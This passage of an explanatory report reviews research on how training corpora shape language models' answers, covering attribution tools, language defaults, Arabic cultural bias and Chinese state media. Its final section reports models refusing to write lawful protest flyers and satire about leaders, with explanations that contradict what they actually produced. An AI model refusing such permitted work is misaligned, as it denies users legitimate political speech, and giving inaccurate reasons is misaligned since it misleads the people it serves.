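A model's answers could correlate more strongly with a corpus than with the public by chance. Xu and colleagues checked for this with the Williams test, which assesses whether two correlations that share a variable, in this case the model's answers, differ significantly. GPT-4o and both OLMo models were significantly closer to Dolma and two other web corpora, RedPajama and OSCAR, than to the groups of people. Llama 3 70B was not significantly closer to the corpora. Its correlations with RedPajama (0.53) and Democratic respondents (0.48) were too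 close to rule out chance.

The same results show the problem of corpora leaning in the same direction. Six of the eight models correlated significantly with all three corpora, regardless of which they were trained on. The six include the OLMo models, which were trained on Dolma but not the other two, and GPT-4o, whose corpus is secret. The exceptions were T0 and the multilingual model BLOOMZ. T0 correlated most strongly with C4, its own corpus, but not significantly. The study therefore supports the general claim that several models' positions on these cases resemble web text more than Americans' survey answers. It can't show that OLMo would have answered differently if it had been trained on RedPajama.

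Xu and colleagues found no significant link with OLMo's post-training data. This is weak evidence that no link exists, because they found relevant documents for only 15 of the 32 cases in the first post-training set and 10 in the second.

*From Data to Model in Bias* (2026) used language models, prompted to take on various personas, to label C4 text on 15 political topics. It also found a skew to the left, which was clear on social questions such as abortion and gay rights, but the text was fairly balanced on economic ones. In RefinedWeb, by contrast, documents against free-market policy outnumbered those in favour by almost three to one. The difference may come from the corpora or from how the text was selected, since Ceron and colleagues scored only documents that already leaned left or right. Any claim about the economic lean of web text should therefore name the corpus and the method.

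### Tracing an answer back to documents

Correlations compare totals. Tracing tools start from a single answer and look for the training documents behind it. The best-known is OLMoTrace, which Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, built to search the whole training set of an OLMo model, about 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. It works in five steps:

1. It finds every stretch of the answer that occurs word for word in the training data, ignoring stretches that are part of a longer match.
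2. It keeps the most distinctive stretches. To do this, it multiplies together the frequencies of the tokens in each stretch and selects those with the smallest product, one for every 20 tokens of the answer.
3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each.
4. It merges overlapping stretches, and merges excerpts from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents by how much their vocabulary overlaps with the question and the answer.

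An answer of typical length takes the program about four and a half seconds. It is fast because it uses an index of every position in the training data, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows each position, so it can look up a phrase much as a reader looks up a word in a dictionary.

The tool lets an auditor go from a statistical link to specific documents. If a model defends rent control with an unusual phrase, the tool can show whether the phrase occurs in a newspaper column, a campaign leaflet or a post-training example. But Liu and colleagues warn against treating a matching document as a cause of the answer. The model may have learned the view from thousands of other documents that word it differently, and might have given the same answer without the matching one.

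Values are especially hard to trace by matching a model's wording to its training data, because the model's position is often a single word. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applied OLMoTrace to an OLMo 2 model's answers to moral questions. Of the text that matched the training data, 86% was in the model's intermediate reasoning, 12% in its explanation and about 1% in its decision. The matches are mostly useful for identifying where the model's phrases may have come from, and they provide little evidence about why it chose one side.

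Influence functions aim at cause more directly. They estimate how an answer would change if a document had been missing from training, without the cost of retraining the model for every document. The usual formula is

influence = ∇L(answer)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(document)

Here L is the penalty for predicting a text badly, and each gradient ∇L measures how small changes to the model's internal numbers would affect that penalty. H⁻¹ adjusts for how sharply the penalty curves as those numbers change. A document gets a high score if learning from it also makes the answer more likely. H is far too large to compute for a big model, so researchers use approximations.

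Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested whether high influence scores pick out the right text by training small models with and without the sentences that should have taught them something. For facts, such as Paris being the capital of France, they removed sentences that mention both names, and sentences that mention only one if that name was fairly rare. In a model trained on Wikipedia, accuracy on facts with enough support in the training text fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%. Among the ten sentences with the highest influence scores for each fact, just 19% mentioned both names, while 66% mentioned only one.

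Grammar was easier to trace than facts. For sentences like "there are few cars", up to 86% of the top ten contained that construction. A political lean is probably as hard to trace as a fact, or harder, because an auditor has no pair of names to search for and the relevant evidence may be spread thinly over millions of documents.

The choice of tracing method also affects which documents appear to matter. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods on seven models. Methods of the same kind agreed moderately well on how to rank the training documents, but methods based on shared words, on the model's internal states and on gradients agreed little with one another. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) had found a similar split in an 8-billion-parameter model,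 where simple word matching was better at finding documents that state a fact, even though other documents could also influence the answer. The documents that stated a fact and those that influenced the answer overlapped more as models improved, so tracing may work better on larger models than these tests suggest. For now, tracing is most useful for choosing which documents to leave out when researchers retrain a model to test for cause.

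## How the language of the question changes the answer

The political comparisons used English-language corpora. Asking a model in another language changes its answers in two opposing ways. In the weighted sum, a source gets more weight if it is likely to contain the prompt. Hardly any English pages contain questions in Danish, so a Danish prompt shifts nearly all the weight to Danish text and the assumptions of Danish writers. By the same reasoning, a question about China's government should draw more on Chinese news outlets when someone asks it in Chinese.

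But a model may have been trained on very little Danish text about a given topic. Because it uses the same internal numbers for all its languages, it probably then relies on what it learned from English to estimate what a Danish author would write, and it can produce fluent Danish with American content.

### American and British English

A default is easiest to trace from corpus to answer within English itself. American and British forms mean the same thing, so researchers can count them at every stage without judging anyone's values. Using their 1,813 pairs of forms, Nayeem and Rafiei found that American forms outnumbered British ones in six pretraining corpora and in all 21 public post-training datasets they checked. The post-training datasets contained 28.9 million occurrences of the paired forms, and 76% were American. The American share was higher for spelling than for vocabulary, by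 eight percentage points in C4, for example.

The lean also affects how models split text into tokens. The program that does this, a tokenizer, usually keeps common words whole and breaks rare ones into pieces. Across nine tokenizers, British vocabulary needed 13% to 19% more tokens than the matching American words. The gap for spelling was at most about 5%, and one Italian model's tokenizer had no significant gap. The tokenizer of StableLM-2, a British model, splits every form on the list exactly as GPT-4's does, so a developer who reuses an American tokenizer can inherit its lean.

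Nayeem and Rafiei then tested whether models predict British or American forms more easily. They compared pairs of sentences that had the same number of tokens and differed only in whether one form was British or American. All ten models, five base models and their post-trained versions, had a higher average penalty per token on the British sentence. Next-token training on mostly American text should produce this result. The gap was larger after post-training in all five families.

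When a prompt asked only for English, between 66% and 79% of each model's answers were classified as American. Asking for British English made little difference to the three smallest models, which stayed between 63% and 70%. The other seven fell to between 30% and 51%. Some of the remaining American answers were probably misclassified. On news articles, the classifier mistook about one British passage in ten for an American one, and a 50-word answer may contain few forms that differ between the two varieties. The evidence is consistent at every stage, but it is still correlational because the researchers did not retrain a model on more British text.

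### American facts in other languages

A similar default appears when people ask factual questions in other languages. *Location Not Found* (Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models in 12 languages on 44 questions whose answers depend on the country, such as the emergency phone number or the end of the tax year. The questions didn't name a country. In the 11 languages other than English, half of the responses included the American answer. Coincidence would explain about 26%, because countries often share an answer.

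The difference overstates how often a user would be misled. In 17.5% of responses, the model gave a correct local answer and added an unnecessary American one. In 8.7%, it chose the American option from several valid for the language, such as 911 for the emergency number in Spanish, which is right for Mexico but wrong for Spain. In 6.5%, it replaced the local facts completely with American ones. One model, asked in French when "the constitution" was signed, gave the date of the American one.

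There is also good evidence that models draw more on local text when prompted in the local language. *Beyond Cultural Knowledge* (2026) translated 1,623 Arabic prompts into English and Chinese and scored each answer from 1 to 5 for how well it suited Arab culture. Gemini 3.1 averaged 3.92 in Arabic, 3.26 in English and 3.07 in Chinese. Translation may account for some of the drop, but a model that applied the same values in every language should have scored about the same in all three.

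Weak command of a language can hide this local advantage. A model might have learned more about Nepal from Nepali text than from English text, and still answer worse in Nepali because it understands the question less well. In *The Masked Advantage*, Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two effects with multiple-choice questions in 13 languages and about 80 models. Some questions were about local culture and others needed no local knowledge. They converted the results into ability scores that account for question difficulty, and compared each model's score in the local language with its score in English.

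In Telugu and Nepali, the models' average ability was 1.22 points lower than in English on the general questions, but only 0.27 points lower on the local ones. The local language's advantage, after allowing for weaker command, is therefore

−0.27 − (−1.22) = 0.95

These points are log-odds, so an advantage of 0.95 would raise a 50% chance of a correct answer to about 72%. The advantage was positive in 98% of the charted combinations of model and language.

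Translation could have produced part of this result. The general questions came from a test written in English and translated into the other languages, while the local questions were written in the local language and a model translated them into English. If models do better on a question in its original wording, the subtraction gives a positive number even if local knowledge has no effect. Native speakers discarded the poor translations, which reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it.

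Models also leave some of their cultural knowledge unused when asked in the local language. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models did better when an English prompt named the culture than when a prompt in the local language didn't. But naming the culture made the answers more stereotypical.

### Moral judgements in six languages

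*One Model, Many Morals* (September 2025, since revised) tested 13 open models on moral questions in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. Native speakers of each language supplied the judgements for one of its four question sets, so that answer key did not depend on translation. The models' agreement with those speakers, measured by F1 score, varied widely.

| Language | Agreement with native speakers |
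|---|---|
| English | 0.75 |
| Spanish | 0.63 |
| Chinese | 0.62 |
| Russian | 0.57 |
| Arabic | 0.47 |
| Hindi | 0.32 |

Nor did Chinese have an advantage on a set of questions with a Chinese answer key, where the best score was 0.51, in Russian.

A low score may mean that a model applies English speakers' morals to everyone, but it can also mean that the model handles the language badly. On a yes-or-no question with an evenly split answer key, a model that always gave the same answer would score 0.33, so the 0.32 for Hindi may reflect poor handling of the language more than a moral outlook. The scores for Spanish and Chinese are harder to explain that way.

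The reasons models gave varied less across languages than their verdicts did. When another model classified Qwen3.5-27B's explanations, weighing consequences was the most common approach in every language except Hindi, where appealing to duty was the most common. This suggests a shared style of moral argument, although the evidence comes from one model's explanations.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the language of that reasoning may matter as much as the language of the question. In *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, Li, Kang and De Bie (2026) gave nine models dilemmas in English or Chinese and told them to reason in one of the two languages, testing all four combinations. One set contained 847 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Changing the language of the reasoning moved the share of "yes" verdicts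 by 7.2 percentage points on average, while changing the language of the dilemma moved it by 3.5. Most models were more lenient when both the dilemma and the reasoning were in Chinese.

These figures are net changes. Changing the language of the dilemma reversed about as many individual verdicts as changing the language of the reasoning, but more of the reversals it caused cancelled out. Li and colleagues also found that the moral concerns associated with harsher verdicts kept nearly the same order in every combination of languages, so language mainly changed how severe the models were. Part of the effect may come from role-play, because the instructions included lines such as "You are a native Chinese speaker".

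### What the traces of OLMo 2 can show

*One Model, Many Morals* used OLMoTrace to search for training text behind the moral judgements in more than 26,000 English answers from OLMo 2 32B and about 7,000 answers in the other five languages. The web corpus DCLM supplied more than 90% of the matching documents for English answers and 72% to 78% for Arabic, Hindi and Spanish. It supplied about half for Chinese, where StarCoder, a collection of computer code, supplied many more matches than it did for English. For Russian, DCLM supplied only 18%, and datasets from later stages of training supplied a larger share.

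Most matching web pages were in the same language as the answer, including 97% for English, 89% for Chinese and 85% for Spanish. The pages matching English, Chinese, Hindi and Russian answers came mostly from the corresponding part of the world. For Arabic and Spanish, many pages had no clear cultural origin. Some pages matching non-English answers came from English-speaking Western sources, especially for Arabic, Chinese and Spanish.

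Matches between the model's Hindi answers and Hindi pages don't show that it learned the moral views in those answers there. OLMoTrace matches exact wording, so it can link a Hindi answer to almost nothing but Hindi text. If the model learned from English pages that breaking a promise is wrong, and then wrote this in Hindi, the trace would miss those English pages.

The shares for each corpus are no better a guide to where the model learned its moral principles, because a large corpus produces more matches simply by containing more text. *One Model, Many Morals* also points out that datasets from later training contain many step-by-step explanations, which may match a moral argument in style even if the model learned the principle elsewhere. StarCoder, a corpus of computer code, accounts for a substantial share of the matches for the Chinese answers, though code is an unlikely source of ethics.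 Only about 3% of the tokens in the English answers matched any training text.

### Western names and drinks in Arabic

The most detailed evidence on cultural defaults comes from Arabic. In *Having Beer after Prayer?* (2023), Naous, Ryan and colleagues found that models asked to complete Arabic sentences often supplied Western names and dishes, and suggested alcohol even when the sentence mentioned Islamic prayer. In the models' Arabic stories, characters with Arab names were more often described as "poor" and those with Western names as "wealthy".

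The researchers measured the default with sentences from Arabic tweets in which only an Arab name, dish or place would make sense. They removed the original word and compared the probabilities a model gave to Arab and Western replacements. A model's score is the percentage of comparisons in which the Western word was more likely, so a model that used the context correctly should score close to 0%. Most of the models scored between 40% and 60%.

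A model that chose at random would score 50%, so the scores are better evidence that the models failed to use the cultural cue than that they were strongly biased toward Western words. Starting the prompt with the word "Arab" had little effect, but starting it with a few examples of Arab names or dishes lowered most models' scores.

Models trained only on Arabic text also did poorly, so assumptions carried over from English text can't be the whole explanation. Most multilingual models did worse, which is consistent with carry-over adding to the problem. Naous and colleagues then trained a simple model, which predicted words from counts of four-word sequences, on each of six Arabic corpora and gave each model the same test. Arabic Wikipedia was the most Western, followed by international news and web pages. Local news and tweets were the least Western. Many Arabic Wikipedia articles are about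 Western subjects, and the researchers suggest that machine translation may explain the web pages' result. So a corpus can be entirely in Arabic and still be largely about other places.

### Frequency and the features of Arabic

Naous and Xu (2025), in *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models*, tested whether models handle Arab names and dishes poorly because these are rare in training text. They collected 58,086 names, foods, places and other items in both Arabic and English, and asked models to pick them out of short passages. In Arabic, Llama 3.3 70B identified 95.6% of Western places but only 80.7% of Arab ones. In English, it identified more than 98% of both.

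Rarity alone does not explain the models' errors. Accuracy was low for items that appeared fewer than ten times in mC4, a public web corpus used as a stand-in for the models' undisclosed training data. It was highest for items that appeared between about 1,000 and 100,000 times, but fell for items that appeared more than a million times. That drop was much steeper in Arabic than in English.

Language models have trouble with many of the most frequent Arab names in Arabic text because these names are also ordinary Arabic words. The name of the dish makloube, for instance, also means "flipped". Western names written in Arabic letters seldom have a second meaning. Most models reached nearly 90% accuracy on common Arab place names with only one meaning, but even the 70-billion-parameter models barely reached 70% on those with several. Names can also look like words from other languages that use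 the Arabic script, as with a Moroccan town whose name looks the same as the Persian word for "weight". Tokenizers make this worse when they store a common word as a single token, because the model then receives the same token for the name and the ordinary word.

Naous and Xu do not calculate how much of the gap each cause explains. Their results suggest that more Arabic text would help models recognise rare dishes but would not help much with ambiguous place names. Ambiguity is also a better explanation for failing to recognise a town than for suggesting alcohol after prayer. When the researchers ran the fill-in-the-blank test in both languages, models adapted to Arab contexts better in English than in Arabic for most categories. But they struggled with food and drink in both languages, so the features of Arabic can't be the only cause.

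### Whether more text brings its speakers' values

Machine translation is a cheap way to enlarge a corpus in a language with little text, but translated pages still describe the world of their original writers. In *Multilingual Language Model Pretraining using Machine-translated Data* (2025), a model trained on translated text scored 48.8% on a test of reasoning about Indonesian culture, and 57.6% after further training that included 45 billion tokens of ordinary web text. The further training also included more translated text, so the ordinary web text may not account for all of the gain.

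Translations can still help when native text is scarce. *Scaling, Simplification, and Adaptation* (2025) found that in such cases, training on translations and then on native text often beats training on native text alone. Like translated corpora, translated tests can keep the cultural assumptions of their English originals, as *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing* (2026) notes.

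Where a model's training text comes from seems to matter more than how much of it there is. Zhang and colleagues found no clear link between the resources available in a language and the local-knowledge advantage of using that language. The advantage was larger for models built where the language is spoken, such as Chinese models in Chinese and French models in French. They also tested five models, each adapted to a single language, and all five narrowed the gap with English on general questions. The Greek and Polish models had a larger local-knowledge advantage than general models, but the Persian and Arabic models had a slightly smaller one. In *MSQA* (2026), a test built from native-language sources, a French-oriented model answered 13.1% of questions correctly and a general multilingual model of the same size answered 3.6%, although the models also differ in ways other than their French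 training text.

Models with better skills in a language don't always match its speakers' values more closely. In *Multilingual != Multicultural*, Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025) prompted six models in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese to imagine the opinions of random people on topics such as work, family and religion. They then compared the balance of opinion with the World Values Survey. Among Google's Gemma models, those with better language skills matched the speakers' values more closely in all four languages. Among OpenAI's models, this held only in English, and in Dutch the models with better language skills matched less closely.

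When prompted in Dutch, five of the six models were closer to American values than to Dutch ones. The same was true of three models in Danish and none in Portuguese. The models are several generations old, and their answers were unstable. The highest correlation between a model and a population was only about 0.4.

Newer models also perform unevenly across languages. In *Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment* (2026), GPT-5.2's accuracy in judging values differed by as much as 26 points between languages, while the range for Claude Opus 4.6 was under 12. Qwen-3.5-Plus was weak in English but had the best result in Thai, which the amount of text in each language can hardly explain by itself. An audit should therefore record the number of tokens in each language, how much of the text is translated, and where the rest was written.

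## State-controlled news, followed from the corpus to the answers

If a model relies on Chinese text when it answers in Chinese, its answers are also shaped by what the Chinese government has added to that text or kept out of it. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traces this influence from a public corpus to the answers of commercial chatbots. It reports six linked studies, five about China and one comparing 37 other countries.

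China is a good test case because researchers can identify some of the news text that its government influenced. The Communist Party's Publicity Department sends newspapers scripts to print, and an earlier project had found 530,694 articles from 2012 to 2022 that probably followed such scripts. Waight and colleagues added 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the political thought of Xi Jinping. They call the combined set state-coordinated media.

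### Matching passages and memorised phrases

The first study searched for this text in the Chinese part of CulturaX, which has about 189 million documents. A program compared documents by their five-word sequences and counted a match when the overlap reached 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Two research assistants checked a sample of pairs. Among pairs just above the threshold, one assistant judged that 86% involved copying, either between the two documents or from a shared source, and the other judged that 95% did.

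About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64%, matched. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the rate ran from 3.3% to 24%, depending on the keyword. Documents about soccer and the weather matched at about the overall rate, so the high political rates don't simply reflect stock phrases that occur in all written Chinese. The same method matched only 0.13% of the documents to Chinese Wikipedia.

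A match means a page shares some passages with a state text, and most matched pages are not reprints. Only 12% of matched pages were on known government or news sites, and the ten sites with the most matches include those of a biotech company and a machinery manufacturer. Official wording seems to spread well beyond the outlets that first print it, so an auditor who checked only web addresses would miss most of it. The count also doesn't capture the effect of censorship, because deleted criticism leaves nothing to match.

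OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their corpora, so the second study looked for memorised text in five of their models. The researchers selected 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of the state-coordinated articles and 1,000 typical of the rest of Chinese CulturaX. They gave each model the first ten words of each phrase and checked whether it produced the rest, allowing for small differences. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state phrases, a rate at least as high as for the other phrases.

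Official slogans are formulaic, so a model might complete them by guessing. To check this, the researchers looked up how each opening continued in CulturaX. Only 6% of the state openings had a single recorded continuation, compared with 44% of the web openings, so the state phrases were harder to guess. They were also rarer, with the typical state opening appearing 89 times and the typical web opening 3,469 times. This is good evidence that the models had seen the phrases in training, though the source could also have been a foreign newspaper quoting a party slogan. The test doesn't show that the phrases affect what a model says about politics.

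### Training a model on scripted news

The third study tested for an effect by changing the training text. The researchers took Llama 2 13B, an open model that had seen very little Chinese, and gave it continued pretraining on one of three sets of Chinese documents:

- scripted news articles
- other articles from state-controlled newspapers, matched to the scripted ones by topic, year and length
- web documents of similar length from CulturaX, leaving out any that resembled state-coordinated text

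They then trained every version on the same English instructions so that it could answer questions, and asked each one 144 questions about China in Chinese. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was more favourable to China than the answer from a Llama 2 trained only on the instructions. A rate of 50% would mean no difference.

After training on 6,400 examples of scripted news, each at most 512 tokens long, the retrained model gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time. The web documents and the matched news also raised the rate, but by less. The web documents control for the effect of reading more Chinese, and the matched news controls for the effect of reading the Chinese press on similar subjects, so the scripted articles had an effect beyond both.

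The percentage measures how often an answer was more favourable, not by how much. Some of the differences were large. When the researchers asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the one trained on web documents answered yes. The model trained on unscripted news called the system a hybrid, and the one trained on scripted news called China a democratic country. The results were less clear for a question about whether local elections are fair. The model trained on web documents also called them fair, and its answer wrongly described China as having a multi-party electoral system.

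Training on scripted news in simplified Chinese also shifted answers in other languages. The shift was largest in traditional Chinese and Japanese, smaller in Korean, and smaller still in English. Traditional Chinese, Japanese and Korean share the most tokens with simplified Chinese, in that order. Answers about other countries changed much less than answers about China.

The experiment differs from commercial training in several ways. The model saw the scripted news at the end of its pretraining, when new text tends to have more influence. The researchers also used LoRA, which saves computation by training a small set of added numbers and leaving the original ones fixed. They matched articles only by broad topics, such as local politics, so scripted and unscripted articles may still have differed in subject. When the researchers translated the instructions into Chinese, the effect shrank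 for all three sets, which matters because commercial assistants probably receive some post-training in Chinese. The main result held for a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that scripted news can change a model's answers, but only weak evidence of how much it has changed those of any commercial model.

### The same question in Chinese and English

If text in a language affects answers in that language most, commercial models should describe China more favourably in Chinese than in English. ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026) gives an example from the research. When asked in English whether China is a democracy, ChatGPT answered that China is not generally considered one, but when asked in Chinese, it answered that this depends on the definition of democracy.

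In the fourth study, the researchers asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in both languages. They translated each pair of answers into a single language so that nine research assistants could compare them without knowing which language each question had been asked in. On questions about China, the assistants judged the answer to the Chinese-language version more favourable 75.3% of the time. On other questions they did so 52.8% of the time, close to chance.

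Translating the answers kept the raters from judging the language itself, but it could have changed the tone. The questions about other subjects test whether answers in Chinese are warmer about everything. This control is weaker than it looks from the average, because raters tended to prefer the Chinese-language answer on some of these questions and the English-language answer on others.

The researchers then used language models as judges to compare more models and countries. On questions about China, the judges rated the Chinese-language answer more favourable in 68.8% of answer pairs from Claude 3 Sonnet and 88.2% from the larger Claude 3 Opus. The figures were 72.6% for GPT-3.5 and 84.0% for GPT-4o, so the Chinese answer was more often the favourable one in the more capable model of each family. The judges showed no clear preference on questions about the United States or Britain. Several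 models were also more favourable to Russia and North Korea in Chinese, as one would expect if they had learned from Chinese state media, which covers these governments more favourably.

The fifth study checked whether the researchers' wording had produced the pattern. It used 822 Chinese prompts that people had typed into ChatGPT and 130 questions from two Chinese question-and-answer sites, all mentioning Xi Jinping or the Communist Party. All four models again gave more favourable answers in Chinese. In a separate sample of ChatGPT conversations about Chinese politics, about half began with a request to write something, such as a school essay or work document. People may then pass the model's slant on to readers who never used the model.

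Neither study identifies the cause. Chinese writers may think better of their government than English-language writers do, even without direction from the state, and a model trained on their text would show the same gap.

### Thirty-seven other countries

In the sixth study, the researchers tested whether the gap between languages varies with press freedom. They chose 37 countries other than China that are each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of their national language. Most Turkmen speakers, for example, live in Turkmenistan, so its media probably strongly influence what a model learns about the country in Turkmen. The researchers asked four models 4,941 questions about these countries, their institutions and their leaders, in English and in the national language.

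The less free a country's press, the more likely the models were to give a more favourable answer in that country's language than in English. For countries with the freest press, answers in the national language were about as favourable as those in English, or less so.

A model might write blander or more polite answers in languages it knows poorly, including several spoken in countries with less press freedom. To check this, the researchers asked about the United States and China in all 37 languages. Press freedom did not predict those answers in the same way, although answers in the languages of less free countries were somewhat warmer about China. The main pattern also held when the researchers used Spanish instead of English as the comparison language, and when they used several other measures of media freedom. With Chinese as the comparison language, it held for every model except Claude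 Sonnet.

Only ten of the 37 countries are in the two categories with the least press freedom, and such countries differ from the others in many other ways, including wealth and the amount of text online. The study is therefore a useful test of the explanation developed for China, but could not have established it alone.

### Can Chinese text be favourable without the state?

In general, the models were not more favourable to free countries in those countries' own languages. This counts against explaining the gap in Chinese by a tendency of people everywhere to write more warmly about their own country. Such a tendency would explain that gap, and perhaps why ordinary Chinese web text made Llama 2 more favourable to China, but it should also make models warmer about Denmark in Danish. The same finding counts against the idea that a model infers the user's nationality from the language and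 favours the user's country.

Companies could also have post-trained their models differently in Chinese, perhaps to avoid offending a government. This might explain the results for China, but to produce a pattern that follows press freedom, companies would have had to make similar adjustments in Turkmen, Tajik and other small languages.

It is harder to rule out a weaker version of the first explanation, that citizens of some less free countries may sincerely view their governments more favourably for reasons other than the media. No corpus can fully separate these views from the effects of state control, because censorship changes both what people read and what they dare to post. The best evidence that the state's own wording matters is that scripted news had a stronger effect than matched unscripted news, but this result comes from small open models.

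Waight and colleagues seem right to argue that state control of the media best explains the results of all six studies together, though they don't treat any one study as decisive. Their evidence supports a conclusion about the direction of the influence but not about its size in commercial models, because nobody outside the companies can train such a model with and without the state's text. The researchers believe the influence so far has been unintentional, but anyone who wanted to sway future models could publish large amounts of free text for crawlers to collect.

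The companies had essentially retired every model in the paper by the time it appeared, according to *State media control impacts the output of US-based LLMs*, on the site Good Authority. The researchers therefore repeated the tests of memorisation, of Chinese and English answers, and of press freedom on newer models, adding DeepSeek and Grok. Newer models tend to be even more favourable to China when answering in Chinese. DeepSeek V4 Pro is highly favourable in both Chinese and English, and ranked first for this among nine current models in each language. Comparing a model's answers between languages can therefore miss a slant that it has in every language.

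### State media in 114 languages

Waight and colleagues expect an institution to influence models most when it publishes a lot, repeats its key phrases, and writes in a language that has little other text and few speakers abroad. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, provide a way to find such languages. They searched FineWeb and FineWeb2 for the web addresses of state media outlets, which they define broadly to include public broadcasters such as the BBC. Their dataset, WorldStateMedia, has 118 million articles from 136 countries in 114 languages. Labels from the State Media Monitor database show whether the government controls each outlet's editorial decisions.

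Among English pages from state media, the share from controlled outlets rose in two jumps, from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. In 2016, the number of pages from controlled outlets more than doubled while the number from independent outlets held steady. In late 2024, the number from independent outlets fell to a fraction of its earlier level, which Li and colleagues attribute to publishers blocking crawlers.

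The 93% is a share of a very small category. State media of all kinds supplied 0.36% of English pages in 2013 and 0.19% in 2025. Multiplying the percentages gives the share of all English pages that came from each kind of outlet:

- controlled: 0.36% × 0.39 = 0.14% in 2013, and 0.19% × 0.93 = 0.18% in 2025
- independent: 0.36% × 0.61 = 0.22% in 2013, and 0.19% × 0.07 = 0.01% in 2025

The main difference between the 2013 and 2025 English crawls is that independent public broadcasters almost disappeared from the newest ones. Articles from controlled outlets are only slightly more common. They may make up a larger share of the news in a crawl, but the researchers did not measure that.

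Li and colleagues applied the 2025 labels to every year, although an outlet's classification can change. In 2025, State Media Monitor reclassified the US Agency for Global Media, which oversees Voice of America and Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, from independent to controlled, so a Voice of America article from 2014 counts as controlled. American outlets labeled controlled supplied about 9.2 million English pages, more than Russia's 8.3 million. With the 2022 labels, the controlled share still rises steeply, from 33% to 82%.

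State media supply far more of the text in some smaller languages. The last column below multiplies the first two.

| Language | Pages from state media (%) | Of these, from controlled outlets (%) | Controlled outlets' share of all pages (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8 | 58.5 | 10.4 |
| Belarusian | 7.8 | 59.9 | 4.7 |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 7.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Khmer | 6.8 | 85.1 | 5.8 |
| Māori | 6.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
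| Arabic | 5.3 | 83.3 | 4.4 |

About one Uyghur page in ten comes from an outlet labeled state-controlled. The label covers American broadcasters as well as Chinese ones, so this figure doesn't measure how much of the text presents Beijing's view. In Norwegian Nynorsk and Māori, all the state media pages come from independent broadcasters. A large share of state media therefore doesn't always mean a large share of government messaging, because the pages may come from public service broadcasters.

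For Chinese, the share is 0.2%, about an eighth of the 1.64% that Waight and colleagues found by matching passages. The corpora and definitions differ, but much of the gap probably comes from official wording that appears on pages outside state media.

Governments also differ in how much they publish for foreign readers. For a case study of Russia and Ukraine, the researchers gathered 215,984 English articles from Russian-controlled outlets and 4,066 from Ukrainian ones. One Russian article says Crimea "rejoined" Russia, while a Ukrainian one says Russia "annexed" it. The Russian version would be far more common in a training corpus made up only of these articles, although Western news in a real corpus would probably offset it.

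State media can also influence a chatbot's answers after training, if the chatbot searches for documents before it answers. Li and colleagues tested this with 720 questions about disputed territories and found that giving models a country's state media moved their answers toward that country's claims. An auditor who wants to trace an answer to the corpus should therefore turn search off.

### Chatbots that refuse to criticise leaders

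Another study from July 2026, the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), found a pattern in English that might reflect the same influence. The Board is an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions. It asked ten models from six companies to write protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and governments in ten places. The models refused 14% of requests about places that permit such criticism (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States) and 34% of requests about places that punish it (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey). The requests came from Australia, where the criticism is legal.

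The Board could not determine whether the cause was training data, post-training or deliberate company restrictions. Several results suggest that post-training or company rules matter most. Grok 4 Fast refused none of these requests, while Llama 4 Maverick refused none about the permissive places and 30% about the restrictive ones. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 16% and 59%. Corpora drawn largely from the same web probably don't differ enough to explain these differences, whereas companies clearly differ in what they train their models to refuse. Comparisons between some of the other models are unreliable because the report's text and one of its tables give different figures. For example, the text says Gemini 3 Flash refused nothing, but the table shows it refusing 25% of the requests about Taiwan.

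The refusals don't follow national laws closely either. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% of the requests about Taiwan, which protects political speech, but 7.5% of those about the other permissive places. Llama 4 Maverick wrote every flyer requested against Turkey's president, although Turkey actively punishes such criticism. The models' own explanations also fit the refusals poorly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes said it would not make protest flyers about any political leader, but it produced all five requested flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles.

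The corpus may still influence which requests a model refuses. A model trained to avoid putting people in danger has to learn from its training text what criticism is dangerous, and independent newspapers' reports on people jailed for insulting the Thai king could teach it this. The models' opinions fit this explanation better than the idea that they absorbed propaganda. When the models advised against protest in restrictive places, 57% of their answers mentioned risk, compared with 12% for permissive places. They were also less likely to recommend supporting restrictive governments. Waight and colleagues found answers that were more favourable to governments, whereas most of the models in the Oversight Board's study seem to have been cautious about them. DeepSeek's models were an exception, as they always advised against protesting the Chinese authorities and usually gave favourable opinions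 of them.

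## Auditing a model whose corpus is secret

The companies behind the most widely used chatbots do not publish their training text, so outsiders cannot count what is in it. They can test a model for memorised text, study a public corpus that probably resembles the secret one, and read what the developer discloses. These methods can show that a source is in the corpus, and sometimes which way the corpus leans, but not how much of the corpus each source makes up.

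### Memorised phrases and revealing answers

If a model completes a distinctive phrase word for word, as commercial models did with phrases from Chinese state media, those words were almost certainly in its training data, though not necessarily from their original source. Failure to complete a phrase is only weak evidence that it was absent. The developers of the open Swiss model Apertus trained it with the "Goldfish" objective, which leaves some tokens out of the loss so that the model rarely learns a whole passage. *Apertus* reports that this strongly suppresses verbatim recall. If a closed developer did the same, its model could fail to complete text that appeared many times in its training data.

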